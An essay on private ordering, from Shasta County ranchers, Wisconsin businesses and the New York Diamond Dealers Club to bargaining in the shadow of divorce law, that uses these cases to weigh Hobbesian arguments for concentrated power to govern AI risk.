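# Informal Order in the Shadow of the State, and What It Shows About a Sovereign for AI

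## Hobbes, order without law, and the case for a sovereign over AI

Informal order is the order people keep among themselves by gossip, shunning, boycott and habit, with no judge or police officer taking part. It is one form of what lawyers and economists call private ordering, in which a group makes its own rules, settles its own disputes or punishes its own cheats. Over the past six decades researchers have described private ordering among diamond dealers, cotton merchants, cattle ranchers and fishers, and people now cite their findings in an old debate in political philosophy. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people cannot live in peace without a common power strong enough to compel all of them, but the ranchers and merchants seem to manage without one.

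Several writers now apply Hobbes's reasoning to AI, arguing that only a concentrated power can stop people from building or misusing dangerous systems (the Leviathan argument, for short). Opponents of concentration point to the field studies of groups that keep their own peace. But most of those groups lived in countries with working courts and police, so it isn't obvious what they prove about life without those institutions.

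### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes starts with the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies.

Distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", makes this competition far worse. Someone who has planted a good field has reason to expect that others will try to take it. The sensible protection is to strike first and master as many people as possible before they can do the same. Even a person of modest wants has to reason this way, because some of his neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake and he cannot tell which ones. Hobbes adds that love of glory makes people fight over a word or a smile, but his argument does not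 depend on it.

Hobbes defines war as a period when everyone knows that the others are willing to fight, even if they aren't always fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. During such a period nobody builds or plants much, because nobody can count on keeping the result.

The obvious way out is to make promises, and here the trouble is who performs first. Suppose one farmer agrees to deliver grain now and another agrees to pay for it at harvest. The first has no assurance that the second will pay, because words alone are too weak to hold back greed and ambition. So where no power stands over them both, any reasonable suspicion releases the parties from the deal. Put a common power over them and the suspicion stops being reasonable. The promise is the same as before, but now it binds. (Note that the power has done its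 work here without punishing anybody.)

Hobbes therefore concludes that people need a sovereign. Each person agrees with every other to give up his right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, and to treat its acts as his own. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", Hobbes writes. A small group can't protect its members, because a few extra people on the other side are enough to defeat it, and a large group without a common power disagrees about how to use its strength.

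People who retell Hobbes's argument tend to leave out his answer to "the Fool", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. That answer matters for what AI writers have made of the argument. Hobbes replies that nobody survives alone, and that a known promise-breaker cannot expect any group to take him in for mutual defence, except by mistake. Hobbes is relying here on a reputational sanction, the loss of future dealings because others learn of a breach, before any sovereign exists. He accepted that reputation has force, but not that it has enough to hold a multitude together.

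Hobbes also observed that sovereigns have nobody above them and face each other like gladiators, with their weapons pointing. He did not ask for a sovereign over them, because he thought that states on a war footing still protected the industry of their subjects. Anyone who extends his argument to the whole world is going further than he did.

### The reply from the field

Legal centralism is the view that the state is the chief or only source of rules and enforcement. Scholars usually trace it to Hobbes. The label comes from the legal scholar John Griffiths. Marc Galanter made it a term of criticism in 1981, when he complained that his colleagues studied public courts and overlooked the many other places where people get rules and remedies.

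Robert Ellickson gave the criticism its best-known form in *Order Without Law* (1991). He had studied ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, who settled quarrels over stray cattle by their own rules and largely ignored the county's. He concluded more generally that close-knit groups without a hierarchy can produce much of the internal order that centralists had credited to Leviathan. He called a group close-knit if power is spread widely enough that each member or his allies can hurt and help the others, and if members can easily learn who did what. He argued that such groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' welfare in their everyday dealings with one another.

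Ellickson limits that thesis in three ways. It covers "much" of the order, not all of it. The norms he describes serve members and may harm outsiders. They also govern everyday dealings, which exclude rare catastrophes. The thesis is still a strong reply to Hobbes, because the ranchers had land, cattle, tempers and guns, yet did not need a judge to decide who should mend the fence.

The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Suppose a trader can gain *G* by cheating a partner once. While he stays honest, his existing relationships are worth *v* a year more to him than his outside option, which is whatever he could earn if those relationships ended. He values next year's money at a fraction *δ* of this year's, and the others learn of a breach with probability *p*. If they then cut him off for good, honesty pays as long as

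*G* ≤ *p* × *δv* / (1 − *δ*)

If *v* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, future trade is worth 90 to a trader, who will therefore resist any temptation worth less than 90 if everyone would hear about a breach. If news of a breach spreads only half the time, that threshold falls to 45. Close-knit groups are those with a high *p* and a high *v*.

The formula has no term for the state, but what it describes could still depend on one. A state can lower *v* by opening up other livelihoods to the cheat, and it can make accusing him possible by stopping him from shooting his accusers.

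Libertarian writers who want the market to supply law itself cite the same field studies as proof that it can, which is a much stronger claim than Ellickson's thesis.

### The Leviathan argument for AI

The most careful version comes from a philosopher then at Oxford, Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the inventions so far have been good, some have been mixed, and none has yet destroyed the civilisation that drew it. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one ball of that last kind. At some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". (He sets devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.)

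The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

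Bostrom's leading example is a counterfactual in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. This extends Hobbes's rough equality, in which anyone can kill anyone else, to killing on a much larger scale. But Hobbes's subjects fear death, so the threat of punishment restrains them. The apocalyptic residual does not respond to threats, or to shunning, since the right-hand side of the formula above is zero for a person who places no value on the future. Bostrom therefore asks more of the state than Hobbes did, and wants it to catch such people before they act.

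In his sketch of what that might take, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look into anything suspicious. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Domestic policing does not restrain states themselves, which may have strong incentives to strike first with a new weapon. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such incentives. He therefore wants global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they would gain by breaking a shared rule that others keep.

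The paper describes two concentrations of power, each held by different actors. Each state has the power to watch and intercept individuals within its own population. The power to compel states belongs either to multilateral institutions or to a single superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Either arrangement would satisfy the hypothesis.

The paper's strongest challenge to informal order is about timing. Norms like those in Shasta County develop by trial and error, over years in which people can recover from the errors. Bostrom points out that several decades of acknowledged nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament, and that a new danger might come with only hours or days of warning. A surveillance system takes years to build, so on his account states would need to build it before anyone could see the danger clearly.

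His argument is conditional, and he regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He lists the obvious dangers, such as despots who can no longer be overthrown and a world government that becomes a single point of failure, and he declines to say whether strong surveillance and global governance would be desirable on balance. He also mentions smaller measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms supply synthetic DNA as a service so that their customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

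Four years later, *AI and Leviathan* (2023) applied Hobbes to the problem of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation republished this series of essays by Samuel Hammond from his newsletter, Second Best. The essays date from ChatGPT's first year, and their long forecasts are now of historical interest. Hammond begins by imagining cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could get used to nakedness, line its walls and underwear with lead, or set up an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everybody's glasses. Hammond thinks people could not spontaneously agree to leave the glasses alone, because each person does better with a pair whatever the others do.

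Hammond's second essay recasts the case for Leviathan as one about externalities, the harms that one person's freedom imposes on others. As technology gives individuals more power, they clash more often, and where living side by side is hard, there tends to be either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

Despite the title, he treats the AI Leviathan as one of two ways for liberal democracy to fail, the other being the collapse of the state. He wants a government that keeps pace with AI: one that uses it in its own operations, gives up the functions that AI has made obsolete, and stays in balance with a strong society. He calls this "a constrained AI Leviathan". The concentration of power he favours is thus a capable democratic state, about as strong relative to its citizens as the better ones are now.

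In Hammond's third essay, private ordering spreads nearly everywhere if government stays slow. Gated neighbourhoods scan their visitors, platforms police their users by reputation, and private arbitrators take over from overloaded courts. Hammond says the United States would by then be a failed state, except for scattered pockets that govern themselves. The essay is odd reading for anyone who likes private ordering, because someone else might tell the same story as a success.

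Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) is among the bluntest statements of the case, and its title is its thesis. It opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, since anyone who refuses the tax, then the fine, then jail will end up shot. Yudkowsky first took this as a libertarian lesson that government is violence. He has since come to think that violence takes two different forms and that the difference matters, even if his fellow libertarians disagree. Though he grew up distrusting state force, he shares Hobbes's view that law depends on it.

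The clearest source for the policy itself is Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), which the British broadcaster LBC published in September. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts legislation. He defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human can control, and he argues that only a worldwide ban by governments would remove the threat. The heads of several AI companies had just called for "pacing" development, and he replies that developing superintelligence more slowly does nothing to prevent extinction.

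Miotti wants much less concentrated power than Bostrom's scheme would require. Other AI work, including work for defence, would continue. Governments would hold only the power to forbid superintelligence. They would start with bans at home and bilateral agreements, and the United States and its allies would prevent and deter its development elsewhere. States, which Hobbes compared to gladiators, would make a covenant with each other, and the strongest would enforce it without a world sovereign.

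### Whose coercion stands behind the rule?

The ranchers had a county sheriff, the diamond dealers of New York could take a private award to a public court, and many fishers work under government licences. A defender of Hobbes can therefore say that all the people Ellickson and the others observed already had a common power and didn't bother to call on it.

The objection is a good one, but the presence of a state nearby does not show that it does anything for the group. That depends on what finally happens to a member who breaks a rule and keeps refusing to make amends. In *Norms and Law* (2012), Barak Richman classified private ordering on this basis and complained that scholars had conflated two very different things.

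In the first, which he calls the shadow of the law, the state is the last resort. People settle their disputes privately because they know roughly what a court would do. Ordinary commercial arbitration belongs here, even though it looks private. The parties choose their judge and write their own rules, but the award is worth having because a court will enforce it.

In the other, order without law (he takes the name from Ellickson's book), private force replaces the state's, whether through gossip, expulsion, boycott or violence. He uses Shasta County as his model because the courts there would have enforced only their own law of trespass, which was not the rule the ranchers lived by, so state enforcement cannot explain why the ranchers followed their own rule.

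How formal an arrangement looks is no guide to which kind it is. Richman's examples fill all four boxes:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| State coercion at the end of the line | Business people who settle quarrels without mentioning the contract | Professional arbitration under detailed rules |
| Private coercion at the end of the line | Shasta County ranchers | Merchant judges at medieval fairs, whose rulings set off a boycott |

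Trade associations with written rules and elected arbitrators are hard to classify. They look like arbitration, and Lisa Bernstein, who did the leading studies of them, describes their members as opting out of the courts. Richman groups them with the ranchers, arguing that merchants pay because they fear expulsion and boycott. He also stresses that newcomers struggle to get in because only insiders have a reputation to lose, whereas a public court will enforce a bargain between strangers. He notes that most private orders in history dissolved once reliable courts appeared.

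The distinction is useful, but it applies to one rule at a time. It identifies what secures a particular promise, without showing whether the promisor relies on the state in other parts of his life. A rancher may follow a fencing norm that doesn't depend on county law, but still hold his land under a state title and feel safe because murder is a crime. "Order without law" in Richman's sense is therefore compatible with a background state, meaning a state that exists around an informal order whether or not the order's members use it.

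### Three claims that the cases might support

People who cite the field studies against Leviathan could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They might mean that order needs no state at all. If so, Hobbes was fundamentally wrong. Of the three possible meanings, only this one applies directly to relations between governments, since no court or police force stands above the American and Chinese governments. But the example of a rancher who could call a sheriff cannot establish it, even if he never does. The evidence has to come from groups that really could not get the state's help, such as smugglers, or merchants who traded before there were courts worth using.

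Or they might mean that order needs a state but little use of it. Hobbes could accept most of this. His farmers keep their bargain because a power exists that could enforce it, and a sovereign who has to use force every day is doing badly. The claim would instead contradict legal centralism, the idea that the state must write the rules and hear the disputes. Applied to AI, it would allow the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to run much of their own discipline, as some of their agreements of 2026 propose, provided that courts and regulators backed them. It would give no reassurance about a developer beyond the reach of those courts.

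The remaining possibility is that order needs no more concentrated power than existing states already hold. Someone who gives up on statelessness entirely can still believe this, and it is the claim an opponent of Bostrom most needs, because the world of existing states is what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The field studies bear on it only by analogy. Stray cattle do small, visible, reparable harm, and the county can tolerate a few cheats. Bostrom allows that some large dangers are similar. When emissions do their harm slowly, he says, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The field studies can't settle whether dangerous AI is more like those emissions or like a bomb built at a kitchen table.

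Not everyone who wants a ban has to reject this last claim, either. Miotti could accept that governments already have all the power they need and object only that they have not agreed to use it.

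## How a state that is never called on can change behaviour

Hobbes's sovereign could make two farmers keep a bargain without doing anything to either of them, so long as each knew the other could call on it. Lawyers and economists have since worked out that such an unused power mostly changes what each person can expect if their dealings break down, which can make private promises more or less reliable.

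### Bargaining with a judge in mind

The standard account comes from *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), a paper on divorce by two American law professors. It starts from the fact that most divorcing couples in the United States and England agreed on money and children before they saw a judge. Probably fewer than one divorce in ten involved a dispute that a court had to decide. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes.

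The law could affect those couples' agreements even if a court only approved them, because each spouse negotiates with some idea of what a court would order if the talks failed. Mnookin and Kornhauser call that fallback a bargaining endowment. Suppose a court would order a husband to pay his wife 60, and a trial would cost each of them 10. She would end up with 50 after a trial, so she won't settle for less. He would end up paying 70 in all, so he won't agree to pay more. Any payment between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than going to court, and the width of that range equals the two legal bills they save.

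Suppose the legislature changes the rules so that the court would award only 40. The range falls to between 30 and 50. Nobody sues under either rule, yet the wife can expect to be about 20 poorer. Mnookin and Kornhauser thought something like this was happening with custody. Courts had been dropping their presumption in favour of mothers, which strengthened the bargaining position of fathers who never went to court. Some of those fathers would see more of their children, and others would just pay less alimony. Mnookin later concluded in *Divorce Bargaining* (1985) that the legal system has its main effect on the couples who settle, because there are so many more of them.

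This works only if the court is worth using. If a trial would cost the wife 30, she will accept as little as 30. If it would cost her more than 60, she would lose money by suing, and her husband can ignore the threat. So an expensive court may have little influence on people who stay out of it, and any influence it has will favour whoever can better afford a trial.

Uncertainty about how a judge would rule also affects bargaining. If a judge might give either parent full custody, a parent who cannot bear the risk of losing the child will concede a good deal to avoid the gamble. Mnookin and Kornhauser considered this perverse, since most people would expect a good parent to refuse the gamble.

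The couples had ways of enforcing their deals too. A mother whose support payments stopped could make visits difficult, and a father who was refused visits could stop paying. Courts in most states accepted neither excuse, but retaliation was faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. A father might prefer monthly payments to a lump sum because they left him something to withhold.

The couples may still have needed the court. Mnookin and Kornhauser considered a proposal under which the parent without custody would have no legal right to visit, and the other parent would decide whether to allow it. Under that rule, a father who wanted only weekends could not rely on a promise of weekends, so he might fight for full custody instead. Removing the court from decisions about visits could therefore lead to more lawsuits over custody.

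### Businesses that left the contract in the drawer

Business people seemed to need the courts even less. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, almost all from firms with a presence in Wisconsin. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller for expenses so far and for lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had ever been in a contract case that went through trial.

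Suppliers and customers behaved well mostly because they wanted further business. Salesmen and purchasing agents might have known each other for as long as 25 years. Some industrial buyers sent each supplier's top managers a graded report card, and word of bad work spread at trade meetings and country clubs. Threatening a lawsuit put these relationships and future business at risk.

Even so, Macaulay thought that legal rights could affect a negotiation in which nobody mentioned them. A buyer who asks for something both sides accept as his right is in a stronger position than one who asks for a favour. Firms also turned to the law once a relationship was over. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was one brought by a dealer whose manufacturer had cancelled his franchise. Such a dealer has a showroom he can't use and no goodwill left to protect, so he may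 as well sue.

Marc Galanter, the critic of legal centralism, built a general view of courts on observations like these. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, he counted both using the official machinery and threatening to use it as litigation. Judges decide few cases, but people learn from them what the rules are, what remedies they could get and how much trouble it would be to get them. They then comply, settle or look for a way round the rules. Galanter held, in a phrase that Richman quotes, that courts contribute mainly by "providing a background of norms and procedures" for everyone else's dealings.

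### A game with and without courts

The firms Macaulay studied behaved well partly because they wanted to deal with each other again. The repeated prisoner's dilemma isolates that motive and gives a way to work out what a court adds to it.

Two traders each decide whether to deal honestly or cheat. Each gets *R* if both are honest and *P* if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T* and the victim gets *S*. Because *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, each trader does better in a single round by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they were both honest than if they both cheated.

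Now let them meet every year. Each begins honestly and stays honest until the other cheats, and after that they never cooperate again. As before, *δ* is the fraction at which a trader values next year's money against this year's. A trader who stays honest gets *R* every year, which is worth *R* / (1 − *δ*) in total. One who cheats gets *T* now and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Honesty pays as long as the first total is at least as large as the second, and that simplifies to

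*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

(This is the condition for Ellickson's close-knit groups in another form. *T* − *R* is the gain *G* from cheating, *R* − *P* is the yearly value *v* of the relationship, and a breach is certain to become known.)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so traders can sustain honesty if they value next year's money at least half as much as this year's.

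Suppose next that a court would punish cheating, and that a cheat can expect to lose 1 as a result, perhaps because he runs a one-in-four risk of a fine of 4. That lowers *T* from 5 to 4, and the threshold falls to 1/3. Less patient traders can now trust each other. (The penalty here applies to the original breach and not to traders who later refuse to cooperate.)

But courts also make life easier for a cheat after a breach. If they will enforce a simple contract between strangers, he can find someone else to trade with once his old partner has given up on him. Raising *P* from 1 to 2 to allow for this increases the threshold to 2/3. If the state also punishes the cheat, the threshold returns to 0.5, the same as without courts.

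| What the courts do | *T* | *P* | Threshold | *δ* = 0.4 | *δ* = 0.6 | *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Cheats | Honest | Honest |
| Punish cheating | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Ease life after a breach | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | Cheats | Cheats | Honest |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | Cheats | Honest | Honest |

The most patient traders are honest in every row, so the courts make no difference to their behaviour. The least patient are honest only if courts punish cheating and do nothing to soften its consequences. The traders in between are honest without courts, but would stop being honest if courts only made it easier to find new partners.

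All of this assumes that the traders will be around next year. Suppose that raids and feuds leave only an even chance, each year, that they can go on dealing. Someone who would otherwise value next year's trade at 0.9 now has to value it at 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and cooperation fails. (An expected penalty of 1 would rescue it, but a state that can't stop the raids is unlikely to be good at collecting fines.)

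A state could therefore make private trade possible just by keeping the peace, even if its judges never heard a contract case. Hobbes made much the same point about people who won't plant in wartime. This dependence is easy to miss, because a merchant who explains why he pays his debts will probably mention his reputation, not the police. But *δ* also rises if a clan or a guild keeps the peace instead.

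Honesty can last between traders who meet the threshold, but if they expect each other to cheat, both will still cheat. Hobbes's problem of who performs first is partly a problem of getting started. A court that would penalise a breach gives each side some reason to expect honesty from the other before they have ever traded.

The game also gives both traders the same *P*, but in real life the wrongdoer and the victim may have quite different prospects. A better outside option for the victim can improve the wrongdoer's behaviour by making the victim's threat to leave believable. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law: Divorce Laws and Family Distress*, a later paper on American divorce reform, argues that when states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, they shifted bargaining power towards abused spouses, which might stop the abuse even in marriages that continued.

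### When formal contracts weaken a promise

Economists have found the same conflict inside firms. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) considered an employer who can reward staff through two kinds of contract. An explicit contract ties the reward to something a court could check, such as the number of sales. An implicit contract is a promise to pay a bonus for work the manager judges to be good.

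Measures of work that a court can check are often poor. Sears, the American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need. A manager can take account of honesty and helpfulness, but nobody can prove them to a judge, so a firm that promises to pay for them will be tempted to say the work was poor and keep the money.

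The firm keeps its promises because it benefits from being trusted next year. If it breaks its word, workers will stop believing its promises, and it will have to rely on the explicit contract alone. Baker and colleagues show that if the explicit contract is good enough, the firm loses too little by breaking its word for any implicit contract to survive, even one that would have worked perfectly had there been no explicit contract.

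Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted firm earns 10 a year and would earn 4 on explicit contracts alone. Breaking its word would cost it 6 a year. A better way to measure sales then raises what the firm would earn to 11 if trusted and 8 if not, so breaking its word now costs only 3 a year. If 3 is too little to keep the firm honest, workers will stop believing in the bonus, and the better formal contract will leave the firm earning 8 instead of the original 10.

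A better measure can also let a firm make larger promises. Suppose the explicit contract alone would lose money, so a firm nobody trusts has to shut the job down and earn nothing. If a better measure raises what the trusted firm earns but still leaves the untrusted one with nothing, the firm has more to lose by cheating. In the published abstract, Baker and colleagues describe a case in which neither kind of contract is profitable alone but a suitable combination is. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, used both kinds. It paid piece rates, and in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

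Similar reasoning applies to courts in general. Whether better courts help or harm an informal order depends on whether they do more to improve the relationship or the position of someone who has just betrayed it. If courts let a cheat trade safely with strangers, his old partners have less hold over him, but courts that handle the part of a deal a judge can check may give the partners a more valuable relationship to protect.

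A court may also help a group punish its own members. When a group boycotts a member who cheats, somebody usually finds it profitable to keep dealing with the cheat. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor writing in the magazine Regulation (2001), observed that a boycott is stronger if those who refuse to join it also face a penalty, and that law can support such a penalty without replacing reputation. Although Hadfield wanted private companies to design commercial law and the state only to enforce it, she judged that private contracts and arbitration, as they stood, depended heavily on state law.

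### What an empty courtroom proves

Imagine a market where everybody pays their debts and nobody has sued for twenty years. If the traders have a *δ* of 0.9, they would be honest with or without a court. If they have a *δ* of 0.4, they are honest only because a court would punish them otherwise. Trade would continue without the court in the first case and collapse in the second. But while the court is open, traders are honest and nobody sues in either case, so the lack of lawsuits is no evidence of which case it is.

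The lawsuits that do happen aren't much of a guide either. Mnookin and Kornhauser list reasons a couple might go to trial even though both would gain by settling: spite, a failed bluff, overconfidence about winning, or something they can't divide. A rise in lawsuits may mean only that people have become less sure what a judge would do.

Richman puts Macaulay's business people in the shadow of the law, which fits much of what they told Macaulay, but not all of it. Seven said their firms regularly used requirements contracts in Wisconsin, in which a supplier agrees to provide as much of a product as the buyer turns out to need. Courts there probably would not have enforced such contracts. None of the seven thought this made any difference, including three company lawyers who already knew the law. A large packaging manufacturer also checked its orders for five days in each of four years. It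 had failed to agree terms, or to form a binding contract at all, in 75 per cent of the orders checked for 1953 and almost 60 per cent of those for 1956.

These cases are stronger evidence than an absence of lawsuits, because a firm that keeps a promise it knows no court will enforce can't be doing so for fear of a suit over that promise. But they don't show that the firms could have managed without courts. A supplier could presumably sue for the price of goods he had already delivered, and the firms may have saved their unenforceable promises for partners they had learned to trust in safer deals.

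The law can influence people even when they don't follow the legal rule. In the divorce model, a mother whom a court would give full custody may agree to share it in return for a larger income. The arrangement is very different from what the court would have ordered, but she got the money because she had a right to full custody that she could give up. Whether people receive anything for giving up a legal right is therefore a better test of the law's influence than whether they follow the rule. By this test, the ranchers of Shasta County are a strong case of order without law. In a passage that Richman quotes, Ellickson reports that neighbours there did not bargain from their legal entitlements at all.

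People also need some idea of what the law is before they can bargain from it. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats the extent of the law's influence as an open question. It proposes that this influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they involve their lawyers and whom they turn to for information. Someone with bad information might give something up because they wrongly believe the other side has a legal right to it.

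A state may have influenced a group before anyone began observing it. *What's So Private about Private Ordering* argues that states have often deliberately helped to create the groups that scholars present as private, including New York's diamond dealers and the Shasta ranchers. If that is right, a state could have been decisive in setting up an order that now runs without it.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the court or the penalty and track how the same people behave, or from studies of people who never had a court to call on.

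## Courts behind merchants' private tribunals

Diamond dealers and cotton merchants rarely sue each other, but unlike the firms Macaulay studied, they have their own tribunals. Their trade associations hear members' disputes, award damages and punish members who refuse to pay. We can therefore see what a public court still has to do when the loser resists a private ruling.

### From a handshake to a judgment

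The best-known of these tribunals belongs to the Diamond Dealers Club of New York, a trading club (or "bourse") for people who cut, sell and broker gems. When *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described the club, it had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. Members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed their pictures for ten days so that members could object. New members had to promise to bring any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators.

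A member who wants another's stone writes his offer on an envelope containing the stone and signs across the seal. The offer normally stands until one o'clock the next day. The seller accepts with the words "mazel and broche" (luck and blessing), which bind them both. If they deal in the club's trading hall, an employee weighs the stone and issues a single slip, which the seller keeps and which settles any later argument about whether the sale happened. The buyer often takes the stone at once but has 30 or 60 days to pay, roughly the time he needs to cut it. The seller is then in the position of Hobbes's farmer who has already delivered the grain.

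If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller can complain to the club. When the facts are clear, a committee of elected members can fine the buyer up to $1,000 and bar him from the hall for up to 20 days. If the buyer and seller disagree about important facts, they must try conciliation before the case goes to arbitration. Bernstein reports that members brought around 150 disputes a year and settled an estimated 85 per cent of them in conciliation. That would leave about 22 for the arbitrators, but she also says that 30 to 40 a year went to judgment, either way a minority of the disputes.

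The arbitrators, who are also dealers, rule within ten days of the hearing and give no reasons. In hard cases they draw on trade custom, a little common sense, some Jewish law and, last, the common law. They can impose penalties as well as award compensation. One dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone had to apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. Many dealers find the results unpredictable and suspect the panel of splitting the difference, which gives them another reason to settle.

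If the loser pays promptly, the affair stays officially secret. If he hasn't complied within ten working days, the club posts the decision and his picture in its rooms and informs the rest of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which had twenty members at the time. A dealer who belonged to one bourse could trade at all of them, and each had agreed to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. Bernstein thought the club could put a dealer out of business almost at once this way.

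The club can also suspend or expel him. It prefers suspension because an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing more to lose and sue the club, possibly under competition law.

The winner can also ask a New York court to confirm the arbitrators' award, which turns it into a judgment with the same force as the court's own. If the winner has to do this, the club's rules add 15 per cent to the debt to cover his legal costs.

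### Rarely needed, or useless?

Bernstein found that winners rarely had to ask a court to confirm their awards. Court cases soon become public knowledge, so a dealer who refuses to pay until the winner goes to court loses the secrecy he could have kept by paying. The arbitrators sometimes also began proceedings in a rabbinical court, which could ban an Orthodox dealer from Jewish community life.

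Dealers also told her that they offered the same terms to people outside the club, who had no duty to arbitrate. Lawsuits between two outsiders were rare too. She concluded that dealers kept their word mainly to protect their reputations, and that the club's arbitrators and the right to go to court explained little of this.

The point about terms is good evidence, because a seller who relied on the arbitrators ought to charge more, or demand cash, when the arbitrators have no authority over the buyer. But many outsiders hoped to join the club, so they had reason to behave like members. Some dealers who left a new club in Los Angeles in the early 1980s also gave its lack of arbitration as one reason for leaving.

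Richman disagrees with Bernstein about why nobody asks a court to confirm an award. He thinks it would be futile. He argues that the trade punishes its own members because courts are bad at collecting from them, so the courts are not a backstop that dealers happen not to need. If merchants only wanted a faster and more expert judge, they could arbitrate privately and leave the collecting to the courts, as many industries do. They would have little reason to rely on boycotts, which have the added drawback of shutting out newcomers.

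He also points to Mumbai, the centre of an Indian trade that handles about 95 per cent of the world's diamonds. Mumbai had no arbitrators. A merchant there told him that people who couldn't settle a disagreement would ask a senior, respected person in the industry to resolve it. If the trade works there without a tribunal, the tribunal can't be what makes it work in New York.

Richman's view is plausible because diamonds are easy to hide, carry and sell. Bernstein mentions that Jewish families in past centuries valued them partly for these qualities, which helped when they had to flee. The same qualities help a dishonest dealer, and a judgment from a New York court is of little use against someone who has left the country with the stones.

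A small calculation shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose a dealer owes an award of *A*. If he refuses to pay, he loses future trade worth *F*. There is also some chance, *q*, that a court finds enough of his property to collect the award plus the extra 15 per cent. Ignoring his own legal costs, he does better to pay as long as

*A* ≤ *F* + 1.15 × *q* × *A*

Suppose a merchant's future trade is worth $100,000. If the court can never collect (*q* = 0), he will pay awards of up to $100,000. If it can collect half the time (*q* = 0.5), he will pay up to about $235,000. Once *q* passes 0.87, he will pay any award, even if he has no future trade to protect.

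Bernstein and Richman can be read as disagreeing about *q*. As with the empty courtroom, the rarity of confirmations can't settle the disagreement, because dealers pay awards below $100,000 whatever *q* is. The evidence has to come from large awards and from dealers who are leaving the trade.

### A dealer who did go to court

One large award did reach New York's highest court, in *Goldfinger v Lisker* (Alexander, 1986), a dispute between two members of the club. Abraham Goldfinger claimed that Leo Lisker owed him $500,000 from a joint venture, and Lisker denied that there had been one. After a hearing spread over five months, the arbitrators awarded Goldfinger $162,976 in December 1981. Goldfinger asked a court to confirm the award, and Lisker asked the court to throw it out.

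Lisker's best argument concerned the panel's chairman, who had heard that Goldfinger once turned down a settlement of $70,000. The chairman tested the story by talking to Goldfinger alone to see whether he would "break down" and lower his claim. Goldfinger held firm, and the chairman was satisfied. Lisker did not know about the conversation and had no chance to answer it.

Two lower courts confirmed the award anyway. In January 1987 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed them in *Matter of Goldfinger v. Lisker* (1987) and sent the whole dispute to a new arbitration, without deciding who owed what. Judge Alexander accepted that courts will not set an award aside because arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong. But because courts defer so much, he reasoned, they have to protect the integrity of the process, and a private talk with one side about his credibility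 and the size of his claim was misconduct.

Five years after the award, Goldfinger had to start again. This fits Richman's view that courts are poor collectors. But Goldfinger evidently thought a court order was worth having, and whatever pressure the club put on Lisker had not made him pay. One case can't show how often this happened, especially since cases that reach a high court are rarely typical.

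The case is more interesting for the protection the court gave Lisker, the loser, against his own trade's tribunal. Bernstein and Richman write little about him. Bernstein cites another case, from 1984, in which someone circulated a letter in the club accusing a party of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization. A court stopped the club's arbitration and sent the case to an independent arbitrator because a mostly Jewish panel might appear biased. Dealers who know that a court will step in under such circumstances have less to fear when they sign away their right to sue. It is hard to say whether that assurance matters much to them, but a court can provide it without being able to find anybody's diamonds.

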